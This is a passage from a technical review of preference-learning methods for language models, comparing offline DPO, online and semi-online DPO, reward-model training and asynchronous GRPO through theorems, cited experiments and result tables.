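Offline training then treats $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ that best explains the recorded choices. Two-stage training first picks the reward model $\hat r$ that best explains the same choices. It then looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, $H(\pi)$. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the functions that the policies' log-probabilities can express. Both fits then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. For the second stage, the objective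 for each prompt equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + H(\pi) = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, e^{\hat r}/Z(x)\big).$$

Since $e^{\hat r} = \hat\pi$ sums to one, $Z(x) = 1$ and the best policy is $\hat\pi$. For example, if the reward model's scores for three responses are $\log 0.6$, $\log 0.3$ and $\log 0.1$, the second stage produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, just as the policy from offline training does.

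The version with a reference model works similarly. DPO's policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat r}$, which is also the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1$.

The theorems assume that:

- every stage reaches its exact optimum;
- reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions;
- in the version with a reference model, the network can represent the policy that fits the data best among all possible policies.

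These results don't assume good coverage or plentiful data, because the two procedures also produce the same errors. They are compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that DPO needs broader coverage, because that analysis bounds the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, so the two rewards can't express the same functions.

Exact optimisation is a strong assumption because, with only one label per pair, a sufficiently flexible model usually has no finite optimum. This weakness motivated IPO. Real runs stop early, and the theorem doesn't determine where two different procedures will stop.

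Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about SPIN, a 2024 method that treats a human demonstration as the winner and the policy's own sample as the loser. With a linear loss, SPIN's expected update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning, because lowering the probability of all the policy's own samples with equal weight has no effect on the average update. This result requires no assumption about what the models can express, but it doesn't cover losses that weight the samples unequally.

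### The same loss on different pairs

To find out where the equivalence fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. Policies and reward models of a given size started from the same supervised fine-tuned model. Their architectures differed only in the final linear layer, which in the reward model produces one score instead of next-token probabilities.

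The team trained every policy with the DPO loss and the same settings. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top one as the winner and the bottom one as the loser. One pass took the same number of gradient steps online and offline. GPT-4o compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won, averaged over three training seeds.

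| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO starting from the supervised model beat one pass of offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, an online pass after offline DPO was also seven points better than a second offline pass, so the improvement didn't come simply from more training. At 2.8 billion parameters, running offline DPO before the online pass had no benefit.

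For the "online" runs in this experiment, the team saved compute by sampling all the responses before training and never refreshing them. Other papers would call this offline training on the model's own responses. The six-point advantage therefore can't come from keeping samples fresh as the policy changes. It may come from training on the model's own summaries instead of those in the human dataset, which various policies had written. The pairs also contrast the best and worst of 25 summaries, as labeled by the reward model.

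### The explanations they tested

After ruling out several alternatives, Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this leaves the mechanism unexplained, because the model that labels those samples learned from the same off-policy pairs. Their objection is convincing against the claim that samples supply information about preferences, but less so if samples make existing information easier to use. Information alone can't explain why shuffling Tang and colleagues' online data made training so much worse.

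#### Easier optimisation

Swamy and colleagues doubt that online training has an easier optimisation problem, since online and offline runs minimise the same loss on the same number of pairs. But they did test one version of the idea, that redundant information can sometimes save computation. For example, filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, even if the original clues already determine the answer.

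If on-policy samples help in this way, adding more of them should help further. The team nearly tripled the online training set by generating summaries for the prompts in the supervised dataset. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance with 600 test prompts.

This suggests that the original prompts already provided nearly all the benefit of samples of this kind. Those first samples could still have provided a computational benefit. The additional summaries came from the same starting policy, so the test doesn't show whether samples from later policies make training easier.

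#### Weaker regularisation

DPO may do worse than online methods because it fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but argue that it can't be the whole explanation. They note that HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO, improves on DPO but doesn't fully match online methods, and that SimPO performs well on several benchmarks with no reference model. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying close to the reference model isn't particularly useful.

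Their remaining argument is that both runs in their experiment used the same regulariser. The formula was the same, but DPO regularises the policy only on its training pairs, and the online pairs contain text the policy is more likely to write. The experiment therefore doesn't hold the strength of regularisation constant.

#### More varied data

The best public reward models are trained on a wider range of responses than most DPO policies. On some problems, a reward model may also make better use of such data than a policy can. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. Comparisons between successful routes and all kinds of failed ones are enough to teach a reward model what counts as success, whereas a policy needs to learn which direction to take from every square.

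To test whether this matters for summarisation, the team built a narrower dataset. The supervised model wrote two summaries for each prompt, and GPT-4o chose the better one. Swamy and colleagues report the following win rates for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

- Offline DPO reached 56.8%.
- Online DPO from the supervised model reached 58.8%.
- Online DPO from the offline DPO model reached 65.2%.

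The last result shows that the reward model could improve the policy even though its own training data were narrow. But the gap between the two runs that started from the supervised model fell from 6.4 points to 2.0 when the offline pairs also came from that model. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the initial mismatch between the policy and the human dataset. The comparison isn't conclusive because the labels changed too, and GPT-4o both chose the winners and judged the final models.

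#### Better generalisation

Tajwar and colleagues' account assumes that a reward model can recognise good responses outside the preference data better than an offline policy can. A 2024 study by Lin and colleagues supports this assumption. According to Swamy and colleagues, it found that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well to unfamiliar data than a standard reward model does. Swamy and colleagues point out that such comparisons change two things at once, because DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens and is also tied to a reference model.

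They separated these by training a third kind of model, which uses the sum of log-probabilities as its reward but has no reference model. The table shows the probability each model assigned to people's choices on held-out pairs, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Sum of log-probabilities, no reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
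| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The separate reward model was best on these familiar data and at picking the winner from up to 25 new summaries. With enough summaries to choose from, the other two methods ranked in the same order as in the table. Using DPO's implicit reward to select among the DPO policy's own summaries still improved the win rate, so it could identify some of the policy's better responses without a separate reward model.

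The likelihood figures may exaggerate the difference, because they depend on how far apart a model spreads its scores as well as on how it ranks responses. The separate reward models were also trained with ten times the learning rate and half the batch size. Selecting the best of several summaries depends only on ranking, so that test removes the effect of score spread but not the difference in training settings.

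Swamy and colleagues don't reject better generalisation as an explanation, but they say it leaves open the more basic question of why one network should learn preferences better than another, even on data like the training data, when both start from the same model and see the same pairs.

### Recognising a good response and producing one

One proposed explanation is the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good response and recognising one. Checking a Sudoku solution, for example, is much easier than finding it. If judging a summary is likewise easier than writing one, a reward model has a simpler function to learn than a policy does.

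Swamy and colleagues explain this advantage by observing that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. A large reward model can therefore learn a simple rule from few examples if one exists. The number of parameters alone doesn't give the reward model this advantage, because a standard argument from learning theory implies that reward models and policies need the same amount of data when they can express the same functions.

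But DPO's implicit reward is also a reward function, so why can't DPO find the same simple rule? A policy has to express its preferences one token at a time. In the version without a reference model, the policy's score for adding token $a$ to a partial response $s$ is, up to a constant shared by all the next tokens,

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,a} e^{r(y)}.$$

When a policy chooses a token, it has to account for the combined value of every way the response could continue. Suppose the task is to write ten numbers that total 100. A reward model only has to add them up, while a policy choosing the third number has to account for how the remaining seven could complete the total. Converting a policy into its implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but converting a reward into its optimal policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem. The set of reward models and the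 set of rewards implied by policies can match exactly, even though a given rule is much more complicated to express as a policy.

On this account, online training first finds a simple reward model and then finds a policy that is optimal for it, so it considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline training searches all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage training gives the same result as offline training restricted to the smaller set, provided the network can represent the policies in that set. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than training a reward model first.

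Their evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write comes from varying model size. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries nearly as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. A larger reward model didn't help a small policy either, but a larger policy wrote better summaries. These results fit the hypothesis, but noisy labels could also explain why larger reward models didn't help. If people disagree about a quarter of the pairs, a larger model can learn little more from them.

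### Two tasks where the advantage disappeared

If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging a response is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

They first made the responses easier to produce by asking for summaries of at most two words. A single-token response has no later tokens to plan for, so the policy and the reward should be equally complicated, and two-word summaries come close to that case. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, chose the winners, supplied the reference summaries and judged the results. The supervised model won 6.3% of comparisons, offline DPO 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO 23.2%. The online round therefore added 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points on full-length summaries.

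They then made the reward harder to learn by using ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words appear, in the same order, in a particular human-written summary. Neither the policy nor the reward model has access to that human-written summary. To score perfectly, a reward model would have to encode it for every prompt, and a policy with the same information could reproduce it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a further online round scored 0.352. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so some improvement was still possible.

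Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. In the two-word task, response length affects coverage as well as planning. Differences in probability multiply across tokens, so other models' five-token responses are likely to be much closer to what the policy would generate than their 50-token ones. Twenty-five short samples may also include many duplicates, leaving little contrast between the best and the worst.

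The ROUGE-L result may have an even simpler cause. A reward model that isn't given the reference summary will probably score new responses badly, and any theory in which online training depends on accurate scores would then predict no gain. The offline run also used pairs made from the best and worst of 25 samples from the supervised model, labeled by the metric itself. This gave it perfect labels and most of the advantages that only the online runs had in the main experiment. A more decisive test would vary how hard good responses are to produce while keeping their length, the source of the pairs and the reward model's accuracy the same.

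The reasoning about DPO also has a gap. Tang and colleagues showed that an offline policy can learn to rank the recorded pairs without learning to write good responses, so the difficulty of generating good text doesn't by itself show that an implicit reward must be harder to learn. The implicit reward might instead generalise poorly because it depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, which means two paraphrases can receive quite different rewards. That weakness could appear even on tasks where good responses are easy to write.

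Swamy and colleagues expect the online advantage to grow on tasks that require longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations or agentic tasks, but their experiments don't test this.

### When a model can't express the right answer

The equivalence theorem also fails when reward models and policies can't express the same functions. Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how misspecification can make DPO fail even with unlimited data.

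They describe DPO as a projection. Among the rewards the policy can express, DPO chooses the one whose predicted choices are closest to people's actual choices, with each kind of comparison weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, DPO can't match all of these choices, and the weights determine which comparisons it gets right.

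Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Making the first response more likely therefore makes the second, which is the best, less likely. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has a probability of one third.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first usually wins, so DPO increases $\theta$. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of the three responses become about 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If most comparisons are between the first and second responses instead, DPO decreases $\theta$ and the best response becomes the most likely.

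The labels in this example follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the optimiser finds the exact minimum, and the starting policy covers all three responses equally. DPO can therefore fail even with good coverage. A separate reward model with one score for each response could learn all three rewards from the same data, and optimising the policy against it would increase the probability of the best response. With an accurate reward model, this second stage can't reduce the average reward, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option. But a reward model with the same single parameter as the policy would lead to the same error as DPO.

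Gopalan and colleagues use this analysis to repair DPO without sampling. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers can absorb parts of the true reward that the policy can't represent, and a penalty reduces how much they absorb of what the policy could learn. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 39.3% with AuxDPO, 27.1% with DPO and 31.7% with IPO.

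That is a large improvement for an offline method. However, the test measures how well training on general preferences transfers to factual questions, and it includes no online method, so it doesn't show how much of the online advantage AuxDPO would recover. The theory behind AuxDPO also applies only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point.

### Which method misspecification favours

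Misspecification doesn't always put DPO at a disadvantage. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) show how the better method depends on what the models can express, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| What the models can express | RLHF against offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Equal, both optimal | Same optimum |
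| The true reward, but not the best policy | RLHF at least as good | May still fall short of RLHF |
| The best policy, but not the true reward | DPO at least as good | No gain possible, since DPO is already optimal |
| Neither, with both limited in the same way | Equal | Can beat both |
| Neither, with one more flexible than the other | Either can win | No general ranking |

The second row resembles Swamy and colleagues' account, in which the optimal policy is more complicated than the reward. The fourth row extends their equivalence theorem. If the reward models can express the same rewards that the policies express implicitly, and no others, RLHF and offline DPO reach the same policy, even when it isn't the best possible one.

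Online DPO can beat both in that case, but this doesn't explain how sampling helps without new information, because in Shi and colleagues' analysis the new samples get labels that follow people's true preferences. Swamy and colleagues' version gets its labels from a frozen reward model, so it can't acquire new judgments in the same way.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using a separate model to provide the true rewards. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO beat RLHF when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. The second result suggests that using a weak reward model to reduce the compute needed for online training can hurt performance.

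They also interpret Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L result differently. They argue that online DPO failed to improve on offline DPO because the policy couldn't express the optimal behaviour, a case in which sampling doesn't help. This is plausible for a small model that would have to reproduce thousands of hidden summaries. But their result for that case assumes that the reward model can express the true reward, which would require knowledge of the same hidden text. The task fits better in the rows where neither model can express its target, for which the theory doesn't predict a consistent winner.

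### A reward that takes less data to learn

When data is limited, DPO and methods that train a separate reward model can perform differently even if both models could express the right answer. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses, with a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features of the first token. A reward model can exploit the fact that so few features matter. DPO has to combine the reward for the first token with the value of what could follow it under the reference model, so nearly all $d$ features can become relevant.

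With $n$ comparisons, the squared errors in the learned rewards are roughly

$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}.$$

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. This result is the clearest mathematical support for the idea that a reward can be easier to learn than its optimal policy. It also makes the two-word test harder to interpret, because in theory two tokens are enough to create a gap.

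The reward model gets this low error from an estimator that can use only a limited number of features. A more practical estimator has a proven error bound of about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. DPO's lower bound applies only when $n$ is at least around $d^2$, and with that much data the practical estimator's bound is worse than $d/n$. So the theorem doesn't establish that an ordinary reward model would have the same advantage.

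The experiments are more encouraging. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, both with DPO and as a separate reward model. When data was scarcer, the separate reward model learned people's preferences better than DPO did, on both safety and overall quality. They also point to results from Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in which DPO's implicit reward was worse than a separate reward model.

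### Would more data close the gap?

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues conclude that online training needs less data because it searches fewer policies. If so, the gap between online and offline training should disappear with enough comparisons, since the data would eventually determine the right policy without help from a reward model. If the gap instead exists because the policy can't express the true reward, more comparisons of the same kind won't remove it. A gap caused by an optimisation problem could also persist, because extra data don't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

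In the 2025 version, Swamy and colleagues trained on progressively smaller fractions of the human comparisons and found that online DPO stayed roughly 10 to 12 points ahead. The later version omits this experiment, and its main results on the full dataset show a gap of only about six points, so the trend is more informative than the exact size of the gap.

Swamy and colleagues interpret the steady gap as a sign that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. They may be right, but limited policy capacity would produce the same pattern, as would an optimisation problem that doesn't depend on the amount of data. A larger policy should be able to express more of the true reward, which would shrink any part of the gap caused by limited capacity. In this experiment, doubling the policy's size left the gap almost unchanged, though the reward model doubled in size too.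 Tang and colleagues, who kept their proxy preference model at a fixed size, saw the gap narrow slowly as the policy grew.

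## How often must the training responses be refreshed?

New responses take time to generate, and a person or a model has to judge them, so developers prefer to refresh the training data as rarely as they can. Training on a single fixed batch takes the least work. Iterative DPO repeats sampling, judging and training for a few rounds. In the usual version, which *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes, a preference model trained on the original comparisons judges the responses, so later rounds need no more human labels. Semi-online training refreshes the responses every $s$ updates, and setting $s = 1$ makes it fully online.

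Most of the online advantage appears well before $s$ falls to 1. How much staleness a run can tolerate depends on the loss, the learning rate and the task.

### Who should write a single batch?

A team that can collect only one batch of responses still has to choose which model writes them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the team samples one batch from its own model before DPO begins and mixes it with existing pairs from other models. The team then doesn't have to consult a judge throughout training.

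*Tulu 3* tested whether including a model's own responses in preference pairs helps train an 8-billion-parameter model. For the same prompts, it compared pairs from other models, pairs with one response from the model being trained, and a mixture of both kinds. Including the model's own responses improved average benchmark performance. Even the pairs that the paper calls strictly on-policy contained one response from another model, so the test doesn't show whether both responses should come from the model being trained.

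*CroCo* (2026), which studies preference training across languages, found that EuroLLM-9B improved much more when trained on preference pairs it had generated itself than on pairs from another model. It gained at most 1.7 points from pairs generated by a 3-billion-parameter model, and often gained nothing. The effect appeared whichever model supplied the outside data, so the paper attributes it to the source of the responses rather than their quality.

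When the starting model is weak, the quality of the responses can matter more than whether the model wrote them itself. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a base version of Mistral learned more from responses by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far stronger model, than from its own. The instruction-tuned models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did better with their own responses. Zephyr and Llama showed the same contrast when trained on UltraFeedback.

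### Giving more weight to familiar pairs

A team that can't sample new pairs can still give more weight to the old ones that most resemble what its model would write now. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, derive the weights by imagining that one keeps sampling pairs from the current policy and discards any that aren't in the dataset. Each recorded pair would turn up in proportion to $\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)$, so multiplying its DPO loss by that product should imitate on-policy training without any sampling.

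The raw product is unusable because the probabilities of whole responses vary so much. If one 100-token response has an average token probability of 0.6 and another has 0.5, the first is about 80 million times as likely. Zhou and colleagues therefore average over tokens, and they also adjust for how confident the model is at each position:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

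The denominator is the average probability of a token that the model samples at that point. Text typical of the model gets a weight near 1, whether or not the model is sure of its next word. Each pair's loss is then multiplied by $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$.

Averaging over tokens keeps training stable but removes most of the correction. At equal confidence, the response that is 80 million times less likely loses only a sixth of its weight. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO doesn't properly correct for off-policy data, though WPO consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments too.

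The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, averaged over five training runs for DPO and WPO. The outside pairs come from UltraFeedback. For the mixed data, GPT-4 Turbo scored six responses per prompt, five sampled from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo itself.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO, outside pairs | 20.6 | 28.2 |
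| WPO, outside pairs | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO, mixed data | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| WPO, mixed data | 42.0 | 45.8 |

Reweighting raised the scores by 4 to 6 points on outside pairs, while switching DPO to the mixed data raised them by 16 to 17. The mixed data also brought new labels and answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which AlpacaEval compares each model with, so the larger gain isn't due to fresh responses alone. Still, reweighting can't supply responses that the dataset lacks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't fully close the gap to on-policy training.

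Weighting pairs by the loser's probability alone worked about as well as using both responses' probabilities, but using the winner's alone was usually worse than plain DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of a response does the most harm when the model was already very unlikely to give it.

The source of the winning response can matter too. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports that, in tests on MATH, DPO scored 3 to 4 points lower when the winning solutions came from the dataset and the losing ones from the model than when both came from the model. The dataset's solutions may have been further from the model's usual style than the chat responses in UltraFeedback were.

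### Adding a second round

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, proposed iterative DPO alongside a loss of their own, the pairwise cringe loss. It imitates the winner in the ordinary way. For each token of the loser, it samples an alternative from the model's five most likely other tokens and trains the model to score that alternative higher. The probability taken from the loser is therefore more likely to go to something plausible. A gate,

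$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{b - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{\tau}\right),$$

switches the loss off once the winner is much more likely than the loser, with $b$ and $\tau$ setting where and how sharply.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm. This model then wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and AlpacaFarm's reward model picked the best and worst to form a new pair. In a second round, the team trained on the old and new pairs together. The percentages are win rates against an older OpenAI model, averaged over three runs.

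| Loss | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Pairwise cringe | 52.0 | 54.7 |

Results improved by about 3 points with both losses, but fresher responses may not explain the whole gain. The second round also tripled the number of prompts. Training restarted from the supervised model each round, so the new pairs came from a better policy than the one trained on them. A matching run on 20,000 extra prompts with responses from the supervised model would have separated the effect of more prompts from that of fresher responses.

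### From a fixed batch to a refresh at every update

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the refresh interval much more systematically. In mathematics, each DPO pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For open-ended instructions, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. An 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst responses. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the open-ended results.

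| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | unstable | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | not run | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
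| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates ($s=100$) worked as well as refreshing them at every update. The standard errors on Math500 are more than a point, so the ranking of the semi-online and online runs there means little. On a larger test set of 1,980 problems, the scores were 39.3% with $s=100$, 39.6% online and 36.4% offline.

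The open-ended results are nearly as good for semi-online training. With $s=10$, DPO came within 2 points of online DPO on three of the four measures. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, it was 7 points behind, but setting $s=5$ removed almost all of that deficit.

#### How much of the offline gap comes from stale responses?

Offline DPO trailed online DPO by 5 points on Math500 and by 30 on AlpacaEval with the older judge. Stale responses probably explain only part of the AlpacaEval gap, because the offline run also had fewer different pairs to learn from. Open-ended training used 32 prompts per update, so it went through all 1,000 prompts every 32 updates, and it lasted 1,500 updates. The offline run could therefore reuse the same pairs about 47 times, while the online run could learn from up to 48,000 different pairs.

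Lanchantin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts, so repetition didn't necessarily hurt the offline result. But the offline run still trained on at most 1,000 pairs. Sampling 48,000 pairs from the starting model in advance would have made a fairer baseline. Repetition was less of a problem in mathematics, where one pass through the roughly 257,000 training problems takes about 4,000 updates.

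The reward model also favoured long responses, and the online and semi-online policies learned to write more. To compensate, the team divided rewards by length when choosing checkpoints, and AlpacaEval corrects its scores for length. These steps should remove much of the bias, but the policies could still have learned other habits that both the reward model and the GPT-4 judges score highly.

The instability at $s=100$ may be due as much to the settings as to the open-ended tasks. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01 for these tasks, compared with 0.1 for mathematics, so the policy could move further from the reference model between refreshes. A hundred updates also covered the small set of prompts three times. The team tested only one starting model, and the longest stable interval might differ for others.

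### Refreshing the reference model

In the mathematics experiment, the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the generator, but the offline run kept its reference fixed. Part of the 5-point gap could therefore come from updating the reference model. The open-ended runs all used a fixed reference, so they don't have this problem.

When the reference model was not updated, online DPO on mathematics was prone to collapse into very short responses, and its accuracy fell. Early in training, the model's short solutions were more often correct than its long ones, so shortening every response was an easy way to earn reward at first.

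*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives another reason to update the reference. The size of a DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is 0.5 at $\Delta = 0$ but only 0.007 at $\Delta = 50$, so learning almost stops on pairs the policy already separates well. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns $\Delta$ to zero. On an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 50 with a frozen reference, 68 when the reference was updated every 2,000 steps, and 73 when it was updated every 200.

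*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) centres on a moving reference model. Each time the method collects new responses, it sets the reference to the model that generated them, which keeps the policy close to the source of its current data. The team trained Gemma 2B with different numbers of collection phases but the same total number of pairs. The table shows percentage win rates against reference texts, averaged over three runs.

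| Method | Collection phases | Summarization | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| BPO | 2 | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| Online DPO, fixed reference | One per update | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| BPO | One per update | 89.5 | 93.5 |

BPO with only two phases beat fully online DPO on summarization but not on helpfulness. The two methods use different reference models, so this result doesn't show that sampling less often is better. Within BPO, collecting responses more often gave better results. BPO with a single phase is the same as offline DPO, and adding a second phase brought about half of the total gain over offline DPO on summarization and 60% on helpfulness.

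That is encouraging for teams that use human annotators, who can't label new pairs after every update. But the same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect how well each policy learned that model's quirks.

A moving reference also weakens the overall KL penalty. If every phase found the exact optimum for the same reward $r$, the policy after $k$ phases would be

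$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which is the solution for a fixed reference with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Xu, Li and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ throughout, so online DPO with a smaller $\beta$ might have recovered some of BPO's advantage. They did try online DPO with a fixed reference that was already well trained, which should also have loosened the tie to the starting model, and it didn't help.

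The moving reference made training unstable. When the team trained a single LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, performance deteriorated early in the run, so they had to train five adapters and merge them.

### What a longer interval saves

If the responses are refreshed at every update, the processors that train the model wait for the last response in each batch, and those that generate text then wait for the new weights. A single long response can therefore delay both. With a longer interval, the system can generate responses to all the prompts for that interval in parallel, and training can continue on responses from a slightly older model. If generating a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, alternating between them takes 100 seconds per update, while running them at the same time takes 60.

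Lanchantin and colleagues expect the saving to grow with $s$, though they give no timings. The saving should matter most for large models, which generate text slowly.

Asynchronous systems run generation and training continuously, so responses can become stale at two points. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates that happen while the model is writing a response from those that happen while the finished response waits in a queue. Shortening the queue reduces only the staleness from waiting. Long responses become more stale while the model is writing them.

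*DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, reports that 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one update old. But the older responses were 47% longer and came more often from harder problems, which take more text to solve, so an update is more likely to arrive before the model finishes. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap in correctness disappeared. The comparison doesn't show how well a model learns from either kind of response.

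### How stale is too stale?

The most detailed measurements from 2026 concern GRPO on mathematics problems with an answer checker. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the refresh interval, $S$, and the learning rate, $\eta$, for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows how many updates each run completed before its reward collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

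| Updates between refreshes | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\eta = 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product $S\eta$. This makes sense because the gap between the current policy and the one that generated the data grows with both the number of updates and their size. In further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, the limit was between $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. An interval of 32 is therefore safe at a low enough learning rate but causes collapse at a higher one.

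Doubling the interval between refreshes requires roughly halving the learning rate, so that the policy moves about as far in each interval as before. Once the policy is moving as far per interval as it can without harming training, a longer interval doesn't reduce the number of refreshes needed for a given amount of learning. It can still save time by letting generation and training overlap.

Lowering the learning rate can also hide the problem. With a refresh every 16 updates, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 160 but didn't prevent it. At the lower rate, a team that stopped watching after 100 updates would have thought the run was stable. Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern at the same refresh interval, but its collapses came after twice as many updates.

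The collapse times are approximate. Song, Xu and colleagues recorded each collapse as occurring at a refresh, so with an interval of 32 updates, the earliest collapse they could record was at update 32. They also ran most settings only once, although three repeats of the 3-billion-parameter runs at that interval gave identical times.

DPO seems to tolerate much staler data than GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics run used $s=100$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The product of the two, $10^{-4}$, is about 30 times the limit for GRPO. The comparison is rough because the models and optimiser settings differed. Lanchantin and colleagues used a setting that shrinks updates when gradients are small because they had found that it made sudden divergence less common.

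#### Why GRPO is sensitive

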